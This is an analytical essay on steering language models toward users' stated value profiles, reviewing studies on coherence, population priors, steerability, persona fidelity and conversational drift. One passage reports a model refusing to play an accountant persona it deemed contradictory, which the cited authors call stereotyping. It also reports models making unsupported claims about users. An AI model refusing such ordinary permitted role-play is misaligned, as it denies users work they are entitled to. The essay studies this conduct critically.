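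A model can do better by working with specific opinions, as Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) show in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. Their personas are groups, such as Brazilians or Republicans, and the task is to work out what a group thinks without asking it. They take a set of claims, for example that most Brazilians would say women should have equal rights, and label each one true or false at random. A base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, then scores the whole set by how well each label can be predicted from the others:

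score = Σᵢ log P(labelᵢ | all the other labeled claims)

The search repeatedly tries changes to the labels. It accepts those that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, which helps it avoid getting stuck. After several runs from different starting points, the researchers keep the best set of labels and put it in a chat model's prompt as examples of the group's views.

With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on new questions about 13 countries was 63.9 percent without examples, 71.7 percent with inferred examples, and 71.2 percent with examples labeled from real survey answers. On American political questions, the corresponding figures were 69.5, 81.9 and 81.0 percent. The inferred examples also came close to human-labeled ones on a test of preferred answering styles and on open-ended political writing.

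To check whether coherence was responsible, Mahbub and colleagues changed some labels so that the set was just as accurate but fit together less well. Performance fell on all four datasets, so examples that fit together helped more than equally accurate ones that didn't. For the country questions, the paper's text reports a loss of about eight points, but its fold-by-fold results show 67.0 percent, a loss of less than five.

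The gains were uneven. Accuracy didn't improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. Among American groups, Democrats and Republicans gained but Independents did not, perhaps because they share no party line from which to infer their other views. The views of a user with an unusual combination of values may be similarly hard to infer.

For each of the three countries with the worst results, the researchers added four human answers to the questions on which the model was least certain. They kept those answers fixed and inferred the remaining labels from them. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than thirty points, to 70 percent, compared with only 42 percent when the four questions were chosen at random. Coherence scores fell as accuracy rose. The labels that fit together best had been wrong about real people, and accuracy improved when people's answers were allowed to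 override the pattern.

In this method, coherence depends on what the base model has learned about which opinions go together, not on the value circle. The method targets a group's majority view rather than one person's values. One could reasonably infer that it extends to an individual's value profile, but these experiments don't test that.

### How a developer could enforce the pattern

A developer could use the human pattern to fill in missing values, to correct stated ones, or to rule some profiles out. A standard statistical formula covers the first two. Let s be the profile the user states, p the profile the model will use, and C the table of human correlations, with every value measured in standard deviations from the population average. The model picks the p that minimizes

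Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ)² / σ² + pᵀC⁻¹p

The sum penalizes departures from the request on each value the user named. The other term penalizes profiles that are rare among people. A larger σ² gives the user's stated numbers less weight.

If σ² is close to zero, the named values stay as stated and the human pattern serves only as a soft prior on the missing ones. Mahbub and colleagues do something similar when they fix the human answers and infer the others.

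With a larger σ², the model also corrects the values the user stated. The table shows what happens to two requests when σ² is 0.2.

| Assumed correlation | Request for +2 and +2 becomes | Request for +2 and −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, the strong end of Steinmetz and colleagues' range | +1.60 and +1.60 | +1.71 and −1.71 |
| −0.6 | +1.33 and +1.33 | +1.78 and −1.78 |
| −1, the cosine rule for exact opposites | 0 and 0 | +1.82 and −1.82 |

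With a correlation consistent with the surveys, the model reduces the unusual request only slightly more than the ordinary one. Under the cosine rule, it removes the unusual request completely. A correction therefore has to exaggerate how far people's values trade off to make much difference.

A hard limit would go further and reject certain profiles, such as any that scores two opposing values above +1. That may suit a simulation, where a designer invents the population. Heidari et al. (2018), in *Simulations with Values*, used Schwartz's theory to drive the behavior of simulated agents, though they note that values usually play an explicit role only in life-changing decisions.

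Some direct evidence on soft and hard enforcement comes from the related task of detecting which values a sentence expresses. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) started with a classifier that judges each of the nineteen values separately. They then chose the set of values with the best total score, after adding a small bonus for neighbors on the circle and subtracting a penalty for opposites. Strong evidence in the sentence could outweigh the penalty, because they wanted the circle to be a "soft inductive bias, not a hard constraint".

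This made the predicted sets fit the circle better without reducing accuracy, though Yeste and Rosso had chosen the settings to preserve it. Neither a random ordering of the values nor a table of which values occur together in the training data produced this gain. Describing the circle in a prompt to a 72-billion-parameter model changed its answers but worked less well. They also cite earlier work in which stricter uses of the theory caused systems to miss values or pass errors along. Hard rules are a risky way to handle users' requests if they don't work for identifying values in text, where people often voice both sides of a conflict.

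### Whether a regularity can be a norm

One objection is that what most people do doesn't determine what anyone should do. Few people learn both the harp and welding, but that is no reason for a teacher to discourage a student from learning both.

The objection doesn't apply to values the user hasn't named. A model that guesses that a user who values self-direction highly places little value on security is predicting the user's values, not prescribing them, and the user can correct the guess with a sentence. In a simulation, the norm comes from the researcher, who wants realistic participants.

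Changing values that the user has stated needs a stronger defense. One possible defense is that the human pattern exists for a good reason. In an earlier version of their paper, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) take up Bardi and colleagues' idea that discomfort gradually pushes people who hold competing values toward a more coherent set. If so, the pattern reflects what many people have learned from living with these conflicts, and a model that ignores it could encourage users to want things that will make them miserable. But this only gives the model a reason to mention the conflict. The user may already know about it, and someone torn between a job and a business may want help with exactly that.

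Mahbub and colleagues offer a more philosophical defense based on reflective equilibrium, the idea in ethics that people justify their views by adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together. On their account, a set of values is valid because it is consistent as a whole, and being right on each point matters less. That would make coherence a norm, but their score measures whether a model can predict some of a persona's views from the others. A person could spend years working out how to live with both independence and safety, reach a consistent position, and still be hard to predict.

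## The case for carrying out any combination a user names

Someone whose views are hard to predict may still know exactly what they want from a model. On this view, each value in a profile is a separate setting that the user controls. If the user sets self-direction and security to +2 each, the model should aim for both, however few people share that combination.

### One target for each value

Kim and colleagues supply the formal version, which they call steerability with intensity. The user gives a question x and a list of pairs (aᵢ, λᵢ), where aᵢ is a value and λᵢ is the intensity wanted. The model M then generates a response y:

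y ~ M(x, {(a₁, λ₁), …, (aₖ, λₖ)})

The model is steerable if

I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every i

where I measures how strongly the response expresses a value. For the business question, the answer has to come close to +2 on both values. The definition places no restriction on which targets can appear together. Setting self-direction to +2 doesn't narrow the range allowed for security, and the definition has no counterpart to the table of human correlations in the correction formula.

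The scoring also treats each value separately, so a high score for self-direction does not in itself lower a response's score for security. To score a response for security, a judge model ranks it three times among five texts whose security scores are already known. A statistical model then finds the score, between −10 and 10, that best fits the rankings. Self-direction has its own set of comparison texts.

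Kim and colleagues offer all this as a way to measure control over a model. They don't argue that users are entitled to any combination they like, so anyone defending that claim has to find support for it elsewhere.

The nearest working system ranks social media posts. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave users a slider from −1 to 1 for each of the nineteen values. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the post's score is

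score = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where wᵢ is the user's weight for value i and vᵢ is the post's rating. The sliders accept any combination. In one of the paper's examples, a user called Jeanne promotes caring and similar values and turns down most of the self-enhancement values opposite them. She turns achievement up, though, because she wants to hear about her colleagues' successes. A system that treated this as a mistake would hide the posts she asked for.

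### Whether averages bind an individual

In that study, 47 people could move all nineteen sliders. They tended to give similar weights to neighboring values and different weights to opposing ones, but only slightly, with an average correlation of −0.15 between two values' distance on the circle and the product of their weights. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking about trade-offs. Individuals could still depart widely from the pattern, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 2 percent of the variation. The slider settings followed each person's answers to the values questionnaire more closely, with an average correlation of 0.39.

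A deeper problem with correcting a profile is that the correction formula treats the user's numbers as a noisy measurement of some true profile, with σ² representing the noise. That makes sense for a questionnaire, but many requests aren't measurements of anything. A novelist might want dialogue for a smuggler who lives for adventure and would never break a family custom. The smuggler has no true values that the model could estimate better than the novelist can. In that case σ² should be zero, and the formula leaves the stated values unchanged.

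The same goes for a negotiator rehearsing against a union leader who wants both new working methods and guaranteed jobs. If the model plays down the conflict between those aims, the rehearsal becomes easier but less useful. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Chameleon's Limit* that researchers use personas as survey respondents and product testers. Conflicted people may be the ones who expose a badly worded question. The cases of the novelist and the negotiator are inferred, and none of these papers uses them as arguments.

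The argument is weaker for the user with the business plan, who has real values and could misreport them, for instance by dragging a slider to +2 without much thought. But the weak correlation between self-direction and security is a poor reason to overrule what somebody has just said.

Models also often make unsupported guesses about users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three facts about a person and set them tasks such as writing a dating profile or describing the person's apartment. A judge model checked every claim about the person against the three facts. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of the claims went beyond the evidence. On average, 31 percent of claims had no basis, and another 10.5 percent relied on a group pattern instead of evidence about the individual.

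The judge marked down unsupported claims even when they happened to be true, so these figures aren't error rates. The tasks also invited some invention, and none of them involved correcting a stated value. A small pilot is more worrying for value profiles. Models kept notes on a user over eight rounds, and the five that added inferences fastest later removed only 0.4 to 5 percent of those inferences. Sun and colleagues call the result suggestive because they used just two personas and told the models to preserve earlier notes. Still, if a model fills in a low score for security, that guess could easily be mistaken for something the user said. A developer who lets a model guess should at least store its guesses apart from the user's statements.

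A model that quietly turns +2 into +1.6 also makes a choice on the user's behalf, and the user can't object to a change they can't see. One young adult interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) made a similar point about news feeds, saying that judging right and wrong "should be up to them", meaning the readers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues favor more user control but leave open how platforms, communities and users should share it. The stronger claim, that a user's stated profile should be final, is an inference from this work. Even that claim covers only the combination, so a developer can still refuse individual values it considers harmful.

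### The people a prior would erase

A population prior doesn't affect everyone equally. The correction formula changed the request for +2 and +2 more than the ordinary request for +2 and −2. Such a prior can reduce a model's average error while increasing its error for people with rare combinations of values, who may have used a value profile because the default answers didn't suit them.

There may be a lot of these people. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) looked at Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative and found that 44.5 percent held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the opposite side. Holding at least one such belief can be common even if each belief is rare. If a person had an independent 5 percent chance of holding each of the ten, the chance of holding at least one would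 be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Liu, Diab and Fried introduced the term "incongruous persona" for a persona in which one trait makes another less likely in survey data, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. They paired six demographic labels with sixty opinions from Pew Research Center surveys and had seven models write statements in character. They used GPT-4 to label whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt, and its labels agreed closely with those of human raters.

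| Topic | Statements supporting the requested opinion, congruous personas | Incongruous personas |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. Although the prompts stated the unusual opinion outright, the models sometimes wrote the stereotypical one instead. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models overgeneralized from the demographic label, and they warn that this could reinforce stereotypes and polarization. The results come from older models (Llama 2, Tulu 2 and GPT-3.5), so they are weak evidence about current systems. Even among these older models, GPT-3.5 showed no gap on gender.

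*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports a related difficulty in writing style. Changing one property of a text tends to shift others, such as reading difficulty and formality, which limits how well a model can meet requests that go against the usual correlation. The paper's test samples goals evenly from the whole range instead of in proportion to how often people ask for them. A test of value conditioning would need to do the same, because otherwise a model could fail on every rare combination and still get a high average score from the common ones.

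Unusual users don't always fare worse. Sun and colleagues found that models made fewer unsupported claims about people who defied stereotypes than about people who fitted them (37.0 percent against 44.8 percent). The difference held in all twelve models. Perhaps an unexpected fact about a person makes a model less likely to rely on a stereotype. But a model that makes fewer things up about a person may not follow that person's instructions any better.

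More recent work tries to make models follow incongruous personas more faithfully. Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, define incongruity in terms of answers. Given a person's backstory B and a question q, they write the share of people who would give answer r as

p(r) = Pr(Y = r | B, q)

An answer r is incongruous if its probability p(r) is low but it is what the person really thinks. One example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because they worry about the power grid.

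Their method, QuirkyMind, first represents the persona in two ways. It keeps the text of the backstory, and it also adds a summary vector, which a small network turns into artificial tokens that the model reads alongside the text. It then works through several questions the person has answered, pulling its internal representation of the persona toward the real answer and away from the other options. The loss it minimizes is

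L = −log( exp(s(r)) / Σ exp(s(r′)) )

Here, s measures how similar the representation is to an answer, r is the real answer, and the sum runs over all the options. A second loss trains the model to put that answer into words. Finally, LoRA adapters fit the model to particular tasks.

Chu and colleagues tested this on Pew survey respondents in seven topic areas, with no respondent in both the training and test sets. The table compares a plain prompt with the full method.

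| Model | Accuracy on congruous cases | Accuracy on incongruous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% → 39.8% | 27.8% → 36.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5% → 40.6% | 26.8% → 38.2% |

The figures for a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, don't fit together, since its overall accuracy is higher than its accuracy on either group.

The method clearly helps, but incongruity doesn't look like the main obstacle. The gap between the two kinds of case was under two points before training and grew slightly afterward. The full method also includes several of the person's earlier answers, which the plain prompt lacks, so part of the gain may come from having more information about the person. And the models had to predict an answer they hadn't been given. Liu, Diab and Fried's older test, in which the prompt states the unusual combination, is closer to what a user with a value profile is asking for.

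Chu and colleagues classify 60.72 percent of their 9,106 cases as incongruous. For this count, they include any answer that differs from the most common one in the person's group, so the figure does not show that most people hold unusual opinions. If a group splits 40, 35 and 25 percent over three options, 60 percent of its members count as incongruous.

Their error analysis is more useful here. In 12.5 percent of roughly 400 errors, the model turned a persona with conflicting views into a consistent one, and they suspect that training for consistency was partly to blame. This is a reason to worry about using coherence as a norm for value profiles.

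### Unusual profiles and contradictory ones

A model can't carry out a combination that makes no sense, so this view has to distinguish contradictory combinations from unusual ones. Xiao and colleagues had to make this distinction when they built personas from 26 attributes, including age, occupation, politics and personality. They sampled 2,000 profiles, and human annotators screened them for completeness and consistency. The team removed 856, including impossible combinations such as a five-year-old accountant. They deliberately kept odd but real combinations, such as an accountant who is neurotic and disagreeable.

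One of the models they tested, HER-32B, applied a different limit. It refused to play an accountant with high neuroticism, low agreeableness and no education, on the grounds that the profile was contradictory. Xiao and colleagues call this stereotyping, and they're surely right about the personality traits. The objection about education is harder to dismiss, because whether an accountant can have "no education" depends on whether the phrase means no degree or no schooling at all.

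Value profiles are easier to sort, at least on Kim and colleagues' definition. A response has one intensity for each value, so security can't be both +2 and −2, whatever the question. A broad value can also contradict its parts, as when a profile sets self-direction to +2 but both self-direction in thought and self-direction in action to −2. A response can have self-direction and security both at +2, because each value has its own intensity, so that request belongs in the same category as the neurotic accountant. This sorting is an inference from Xiao and colleagues' work, which screened personas, not value profiles.

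A model may also accept a profile without using all of it. A keyword search, which would miss indirect hints, found the assigned gender in 89 percent of the personas' self-introductions but social class in only 23 percent.

### When no answer reaches both targets

The main objection is that a profile can be free of contradiction and still ask for something no answer can provide. Suppose the user has three options, with these invented scores:

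| Advice | Self-direction | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Resign now | +2 | −1 |
| Keep the job and drop the idea | −1 | +2 |
| Take a year's leave | +1 | +1 |

No option comes close to +2 on both. Under Kim and colleagues' definition every answer fails, and a better model wouldn't help.

A defender can reply that calling two values equally important doesn't have to mean maximizing both. By choosing +2 twice, the user may only have meant that neither value should automatically win. The feed sliders already work like this, because only the ratio between the weights matters. Setting two sliders to 1 and the rest to zero produces the same feed as setting those two to 0.5, since halving every score leaves the order of the posts unchanged. With equal weights, the three options total 1, 1 and 2, so the model recommends the leave. Some option always has the highest total, so on this reading the model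 can carry out any combination. This reply is an inference from how such weights behave; Jahanbakhsh and colleagues don't make it.

Equal weights don't always produce a balanced answer, though. If the leave isn't available and the best compromise scores 0.4 on each value, its total of 0.8 is lower than either extreme's. A user who wants to avoid badly neglecting either value needs another rule, such as picking the option whose lower score is highest, which selects the compromise. Kim and colleagues also caution that intensities for different values don't share a common scale, so a user who sets both values to +2 may not be giving them equal importance. In their experiments, models asked for two opposed values tended to favor one of them.

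In feeds, too, combining values makes the effect harder to recognize. People who had changed one slider told their own feed from the platform's usual one 72.6 percent of the time, against 61.5 percent for people who had changed several. Guessing would give 50 percent. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concede that letting people move each slider independently hid some of the conflicts between values. Feeds are also a fairly easy case, because twenty posts can serve different values in turn, while a model advising someone about resigning eventually has to recommend something.

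So the defender has to stop promising that the model will hit every target. Defenders and supporters of the population prior still disagree about what may limit an answer. Suppose the employer improves its offer so that a year's leave would score +2 on both values. A model that follows the user's settings can then deliver the full request, while a model that has already lowered the profile to +1.6 will still aim for less.

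## The case for settling the conflict question by question

A model that lowers a user's profile from +2 to +1.6 does so before it knows what the user will ask. On another view, this is too early, because values conflict only in particular decisions. A profile with self-direction and security both at +2 needs no adjustment until a question involves both. If the user asks whether to insure a laptop, security matters and self-direction hardly does, so the model can honor the full +2 for security.

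### Values that matter and values that apply

Schwartz says that for a value to influence what someone does, it has to be important to the person and relevant in the situation, which makes the situation likely to activate it. He adds that people tend to notice their values when a choice brings two they cherish into conflict.

Experiments with people support both conditions. *Motivated decision-making* (2002) reports that priming environmental values led participants to give more weight to environmental information and make greener consumer choices, though only if they already saw those values as central to who they were. The usual doubts about priming apply, but the studies also found a similar pattern without it. When something drew people's attention to themselves, they donated in line with altruistic values they held as central.

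Some designers of simulated agents use the same idea. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) represents an agent's values as ten numbers that change with the situation, then models the probability of each action given the situation and those numbers.

If relevance matters this much, most questions should not raise the conflict between the values in an odd profile. The WildChat figures from Poole and Jahanbakhsh fit this. Only 92 of the 10,000 opening messages asked for personal advice, and 23 of those 92 contained a value tension, which is the 25 percent reported earlier (95 percent confidence interval, 17 to 35 percent). The count includes tensions between values the user may not hold, so fewer requests would set two of a user's own top priorities against each other. It also leaves out tensions that come up later in a conversation or in tasks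 other than advice.

### From nineteen values to two

Poole and Jahanbakhsh turn the idea into a procedure. The user answers the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the system centers the nineteen value scores by subtracting the user's average from each. The result for each value, u, is positive if the score is above that average and negative if it is below.

When a question arrives, a language model rates how relevant each value is to it. The rating r is 1 for a value at the center of the question, 0.5 for a partial connection and 0 for none. The system then multiplies:

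s = u × r

The two values with the highest s become the targets. If every r is 0, as in a purely factual request, the model answers without steering. Otherwise, the prompt states that the person strongly values the two targets. It also names up to two values that are relevant to the question but have a negative u, and instructs the model to put the targets ahead of them.

The table applies this to the question about leaving a stable job. It uses invented numbers for two users, one with unequal priorities and one whose priorities tie.

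| Value | r | u, unequal | s, unequal | u, tied | s, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction in action | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Personal security | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Achievement | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Conformity to other people | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Caring | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

When the user's priorities are unequal, the target values are self-direction and achievement, and the prompt lists security and conformity as values to play down, so the model will probably advise starting the business. Caring is this user's highest value, but it has no effect here because the question involves nobody who needs care.

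When priorities are tied, the targets are self-direction and security. The prompt describes someone who strongly values both, and the only value left to play down is conformity. The formula therefore produces a prompt that contains the conflict but leaves the model to settle it.

This result doesn't require an exact tie. The prompt names the targets without their scores, so a user with 1.4 for self-direction and 0.5 for security would get the same text as the tied user. If the security score dropped to 0.3, achievement would replace security as a target in the prompt, even though security is central to the question and this user cares about it more than average.

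The formula doesn't use the value circle, so it treats a clash between security and benevolence, as with the friend who wants a loan, the same way as a clash between exact opposites. This is an advantage over any rule that looks for conflict only between values on opposite sides of the circle.

### How well the selection works

To test the method, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had language models write 1,501 first-person scenarios. Each sets two values from different higher-order groups against each other and ends with an open request for advice. Other models checked that people with different priorities could reasonably defend either side. From their survey of Americans, the researchers picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible and paired them with 132 scenarios kept out of training.

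Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers then compared the order of the relevant values in the answer with their order in the user's profile, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the two orders match exactly. Another model judged from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation.

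| What the model was given | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic score |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| The targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| The targeted prompt and steering vectors | 0.478 | 3.163 |
| The targeted prompt and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The targeted prompt did better than the full profile on both measures, although it contains less information about the user. It also raised rank correlation on the two models used as checks, from 0.399 to 0.541 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.214 to 0.354 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

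In a further test, the researchers removed the clause about values to play down, and the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, roughly the level of the full profile. Picking out two relevant values apparently helps little unless the prompt also states which values to play down. This is a problem for the tied user, because neither of the two values that matter most in their question can go into that clause.

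The fall in logic scores is harder to interpret. Fifty-two people rated some of the same answers, and their average dropped only from 4.10 without personalization to 3.88 with the targeted prompt and adapters, while the model judge's average for the same conditions dropped from 3.97 to 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalizes self-interested advice for its content. The human ratings are not a firm standard either, since the raters agreed with one another even less than they agreed with the judge.

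One of the published examples suggests that some of the loss is real. A photographer must choose between a six-month residency and staying to help older neighbors with their medication. Replacing the photographer would be a scramble, and some harm could result. The unpersonalized model advised staying. With achievement and self-direction as targets, the model favored the residency, which suits the profile, but it also wrote that arrangements for the neighbors seemed to be in place. An adviser can put independence first without playing down the consequences for other people.

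Another 51 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly answers expressed particular values. The targeted prompt raised their ratings of the target values from 4.44 to 4.62 and left other values almost unchanged, so readers noticed the intended shift, but it was slight. The adapters may produce a larger shift, but this study didn't test that. The researchers also didn't ask whether people found the personalized advice more useful, because they wanted to measure its match with the profile separately from whether people liked it.

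With this method, answers matched the profile least well for people who put self-enhancement values first. With Gemini and the targeted prompt, the correlation was 0.26 for people whose top value was dominance, a form of power, and 0.42 for those who put concern for all people first. The correlations for self-direction in action and personal security, the two values in the business question, were only 0.31 and 0.29. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that a model's cautious, prosocial defaults make personal values harder to express.

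The relevance ratings remain a weakness. They both select the targets and determine which values count in the evaluation, so if the rater overlooks a value, the mistake won't show in the score. They are also the same for every user, though one person may see a job offer as a question about money and another mainly as one about living near their parents.

### What happens over a whole conversation

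These experiments tested single answers, but someone deciding whether to resign is likely to continue the conversation. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model that played the user. They steered the assistant toward one value while the simulated user pushed for the same value or its opposite. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, including one about leaving a stable job, and five set universalism against power.

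The assistants were Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers steered them with a system prompt or a steering vector, and also tried a version of each that adjusts during the conversation. To follow the values from turn to turn, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's hidden state how strongly it represents each value. Their measure at turn t is

A(t) = z₁(t) − z₂(t)

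where z₁ and z₂ are the standardized probe scores for the two competing values. For the business question, a positive A means that the conversation leans toward self-direction, and a negative one that it leans toward security.

Without steering, all three models leaned toward self-direction over security and toward universalism over power. When the assistant and the user favored opposite values, the side that matched this lean prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases, whether it was the assistant or the user.

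The averages also hid how much some models' scores fell during a conversation. In one condition, a system prompt steered the assistant toward self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen's score began at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The larger Llama's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40 over the ten turns, while the smaller one's stayed fairly steady.

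On the question-by-question view, fading isn't always a fault. If the user mentions in the second turn that they could cover only three months of rent, security becomes more relevant and the advice should change. But responsiveness to new information can't explain every case. When both the system prompt and the user pushed the smaller Llama toward power, it moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back and favored universalism by the seventh.

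Steering vectors resisted this drift better but often made the text incoherent. Steering the smaller Llama toward security when the user also wanted security cut its coherence score from about 93 out of 100 to 28.5. In one conversation about leaving a stable job, the larger Llama's fifth reply broke down into repeating the words "lack of" over and over.

The probe scores warrant some caution because Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on short standalone texts and didn't check its readings of conversations against human judgment. A simulated user may also push more consistently than a real one. But Kim and colleagues found fading by a different method. They set a value once, at the start of a 100-turn conversation of unrelated questions about values, and scored the answers directly. Benevolence drifted toward neutral whether they had set it to +2 or −2.

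One possible remedy is to rate relevance again at every turn and restate the targets. Liscio and colleagues came closest to testing this with an adaptive prompt, which reminded the assistant of its target whenever a judge model detected drift. For self-direction and security, it worked no better than the plain prompt. Reminders that also account for what the user has just said might do better, but neither team tried this.

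The user's priorities can also shift during a conversation. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read fixed AI-written considerations. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but compared with the readers, the people who chatted still shifted toward personal over social values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

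This leaves open which u the formula should use. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that the values active at the moment of choice predict the choice best, which favors using the user's current priorities. But if the conversation caused those priorities to shift, a model that followed them would be acting on its own influence. For a decision as lasting as leaving a job, a profile recorded before the conversation seems safer.

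### When both values apply and neither comes first

The main gap in this view is the case of a user whose profile gives two opposing values equal weight and whose question bears fully on both. The view relies on the question to settle what the profile leaves open, but this question doesn't favor either value.

Every completed questionnaire must contain at least one tie. Each value's score is the average of three whole-number answers from 1 to 6, so there are only 16 possible scores for nineteen values. Most ties will involve values that don't compete, but small leads are hardly more trustworthy than ties. Changing one answer by one step moves a value's score by about a third of a point, and personal security is among the values that the questionnaire measures least reliably. The shift after a ten-minute chat was about as large, although it came mainly from self-enhancement.

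The prompt in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments required the model to take a clear side and not to describe both options as equally good. That is reasonable in an experiment designed to reveal which values an answer favors. But when a user's profile favors the opposing values equally, this requirement means that something outside the profile has to determine the answer, most likely the model's own leaning.

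One of the unsteered conversations that Liscio and colleagues publish shows how this could happen. The larger Llama's first reply about leaving a stable job was balanced. When the user went on to describe staying as a slow failure through boredom and leaving as a sudden one, the replies leaned toward independence. They moved back only when the user returned to the risk of running out of money. This is one conversation with an old model, but a user in that position could easily mistake the model's preference for the result of their own profile.

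Some philosophers would say that it is a mistake to look for a winner. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the philosopher argues that forcing a ranking on options that are "on a par" distorts the values at stake. Options are on a par when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A common test is to improve one of them slightly. If the job and the business were exactly equal, a raise of ten dollars a month should make the job the better choice, but most people who are torn between the two would still be torn after the raise.

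The formula can't represent this because its scores are numbers. Two options either tie or one scores higher, and raising security from 1.20 to 1.21 breaks the tie. Wang (2025) similarly argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the design of AI agents that optimize several objectives at once prevents them from identifying options that can't be ranked.

Chang proposes that models recognize hard choices and present them to people, who settle them by committing to one option. Wang objects that bringing in a human isn't enough in many settings where agents make decisions. That objection is weaker for personal advice, where the user is already in the conversation. A system could use relevance only to find the conflict, then return the choice to the user or look for a compromise. But it would need a rule for what counts as close enough to a tie, and neither the profile nor the question supplies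 one.

### Whether separate answers add up

Answers that are sensible individually may still be inconsistent with each other. Relevance ratings have only three levels, so a change of wording can reverse the advice. Suppose a user's scores are 1.0 for self-direction, 0.8 for security and 1.1 for achievement. They ask, "Should I quit and be my own boss?" If the rater gives self-direction a 1 and the other two 0.5, the products are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.55, and security drops out. A week later they ask, "Should I give up my salary for a business that might fail?" This time the rater may give security the 1 and the other two 0.5. The products become 0.5 for self-direction, 0.8 for security and 0.55 for achievement, so self-direction drops out. The decision is the same, but the first prompt favors leaving and the second favors staying. Developers could reduce this problem by rating several paraphrases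 of each question and averaging the results.

A model's priorities also change with the kind of question. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared how ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, answered an abstract values questionnaire and 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. In the concrete conflicts, conformity lost 0.99 points on average relative to the other values, while self-direction gained 0.65. Security rose in about half the models and fell in the rest. A user who predicted a model's advice from its general statements about values would often be wrong. However, the comparison doesn't show that models are inconsistent from one concrete question to the next.

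This view intends some variation between answers. Someone who takes risks at work may be careful with the mortgage precisely because work has become risky. That plan is coherent because the person remembers one decision while making the other. A model that rates each question separately could favor self-direction when the user asks about resigning, then favor security when the same user asks about buying a home instead of renting. The user would end up with a large monthly payment and no salary, which serves neither value well. To avoid this, the model has to track what it has already advised and what the user has done about it, and u × r has no term for either.

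## Whether one person can hold opposing values

A model needs a rule for users who rank two opposing values equally only if such users exist, and whether they do is the first point on which the three views disagree. Supporters of the human pattern tend to think the value circle shows that self-direction and security exclude each other, and so that a user who asks for both at +2 has probably made a mistake. Those who would carry out any combination think it shows only that people seldom put both first. The answer depends largely on whether a rating measures how much a value matters to someone on its own or compared with that person's other values.

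### Opposite places on a map

A map from multidimensional scaling (MDS) can't settle this. In the four-value example, opposites that correlate at 0.2 gave the same square as opposites at −0.6, once neighbors correlated at 0.6 instead of 0.2. The squared diagonal of a square is twice its squared side, and with distances of √(2(1 − r)) this gives a general condition:

r(opposites) = 2 × r(neighbors) − 1

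Any correlations that meet it produce a square, including 0.8 for neighbors and 0.6 for opposites.

Both squares could even describe people with the same priorities. Suppose the ratings correlate at 0.2 and −0.6, and each person then adds the same amount to all four of their ratings, a large amount if they find everything important and a small one if they find little important. If this amount varies across people as much as the ratings of a single value did, and is unrelated to those ratings, every correlation r becomes (r + 1)/2, so 0.2 rises to 0.6 and −0.6 rises to 0.2. Each person's four values keep the same order and the same gaps between them, but people who rate security above average now tend to rate self-direction above average too.

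### What centering does to the ratings

Real ratings look more like the second case. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) examined the ten values in six samples, the third of which is part of the sixth.

| Sample | Pairs of values that correlate positively | Lowest correlation | Average correlation | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
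| 327 psychology students, UK | 100% | 0.05 | 0.39 | 46% |
| 69 students, UK | 89% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 33% |
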